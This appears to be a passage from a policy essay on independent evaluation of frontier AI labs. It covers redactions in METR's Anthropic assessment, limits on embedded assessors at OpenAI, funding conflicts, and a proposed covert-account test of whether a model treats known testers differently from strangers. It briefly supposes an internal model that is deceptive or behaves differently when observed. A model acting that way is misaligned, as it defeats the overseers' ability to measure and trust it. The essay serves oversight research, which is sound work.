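The lack of a veto is valuable, but redactions can still leave readers with little evidence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic decides whether material falls within the categories it can redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the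 supporting evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

METR was allowed to say this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust. This is far better than secret redaction, but people outside the two organizations still can't check METR's reasoning.

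The restriction on internal models could hide more at OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. If that model is the most deceptive, Transluce can't publish the result, but it can give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public would then depend on the committee to act.

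OpenAI's critics mostly object to the limits on assessors' access. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which makes that route a poor choice for anyone who wants to report a problem quietly.

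OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce agrees with the critics that its access is not comparable to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the program and the choice of assessors but concludes that the program falls short of Altman's promise. Both judgments seem right, since the assessors will see things outsiders normally can't, but OpenAI still controls what they see.

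An assessor that depends on a provider for income or future access may hesitate to criticize it. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and has to approve the staff who take part. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is in a more awkward position. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. He thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work.

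A tester that refuses payment from a company is still under pressure to stay on good terms with it. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with these companies shaped which redactions it contested and which claims it made. This unusually candid admission is good evidence that a company can influence a report without a veto. Any of the four could decline to take part next time.

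A partial remedy is to let assessors publish the conditions they worked under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to this an essential part of the pilot, and Transluce plans to report which requests for more access OpenAI declined. Public funding could also make assessors less dependent on the companies. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims by December 15, 2026 to propose ways for governments to help embedded evaluators, such as funding.

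### Named testing with a covert sample

A provider could combine these designs, because different tests need different kinds of accountability. Named testing makes sense for dangerous capabilities because the tester may receive working exploits or biological information, the provider has to arrange her access anyway, and knowing her name does little to distort measurements of what the model can do. Embedded assessors and vetted specialists could do this work under contracts that let them publish.

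But a known tester can't easily find out how the model treats strangers. To test this, the provider could authorize a small covert test and let a nonprofit keep a record of who the testers are. The example below uses invented numbers.

1. The provider and the nonprofit sign an agreement for three months. It allows 440 prompts from 20 ordinary accounts, lists the permitted subjects, and excludes the most dangerous ones, such as biological weapons. The provider promises not to sue and to restore any account that it suspends because of the test.
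2. The nonprofit recruits 20 people who already use the model under their own names, so nobody needs a false identity. The provider knows that a test will take place, but not who is taking part or when.
3. Before the test starts, the nonprofit sends the provider a digital fingerprint of each account's details, mixed with a random secret. The provider can't work out the accounts from the fingerprints, and the nonprofit can't later add an attacker's account to the list.
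4. Each volunteer sends 22 prompts, while named testers send 440 comparable ones from registered accounts. If the provider suspends a volunteer, the nonprofit records what happened and doesn't intervene until the test is over.
5. Afterward, the nonprofit reveals the details and random secrets only for the suspended accounts. The provider checks them against the fingerprints and restores those accounts. The nonprofit publishes the comparison.

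By the earlier calculation, the nonprofit would need about 430 prompts in each group to tell a 95% refusal rate from a 90% one, so 440 are enough. It would also learn a little about warnings and bans, though 20 accounts are too few to estimate how often the provider makes mistakes.

The provider needs some way to ask in an emergency whether an account belongs to a tester. If it is about to report a volunteer to the police, the nonprofit should be able to stop it. But with unlimited questions, the provider could ask about every suspicious account and identify most of the sample. The agreement might therefore allow three questions during the test, and the nonprofit could publish how many the provider used. If the nonprofit confirmed that an account was a tester's, it would drop that account from the comparison.

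The nonprofit would still hold a list of testers' names that a court could demand or a thief could steal. It can limit the damage by storing only what it needs and deleting the list once the provider has restored the accounts. It also shouldn't depend on the provider for its budget, because the provider could cut its funding after an unfavorable test result.

The sample of covert accounts has to stay small so that it doesn't interfere with ordinary monitoring. The provider's reviewers can keep treating each flagged account as a possible attacker if only 20 accounts in a million are covert tests, but they would have good reason to wonder whether a flagged account was a test if there were 20,000.
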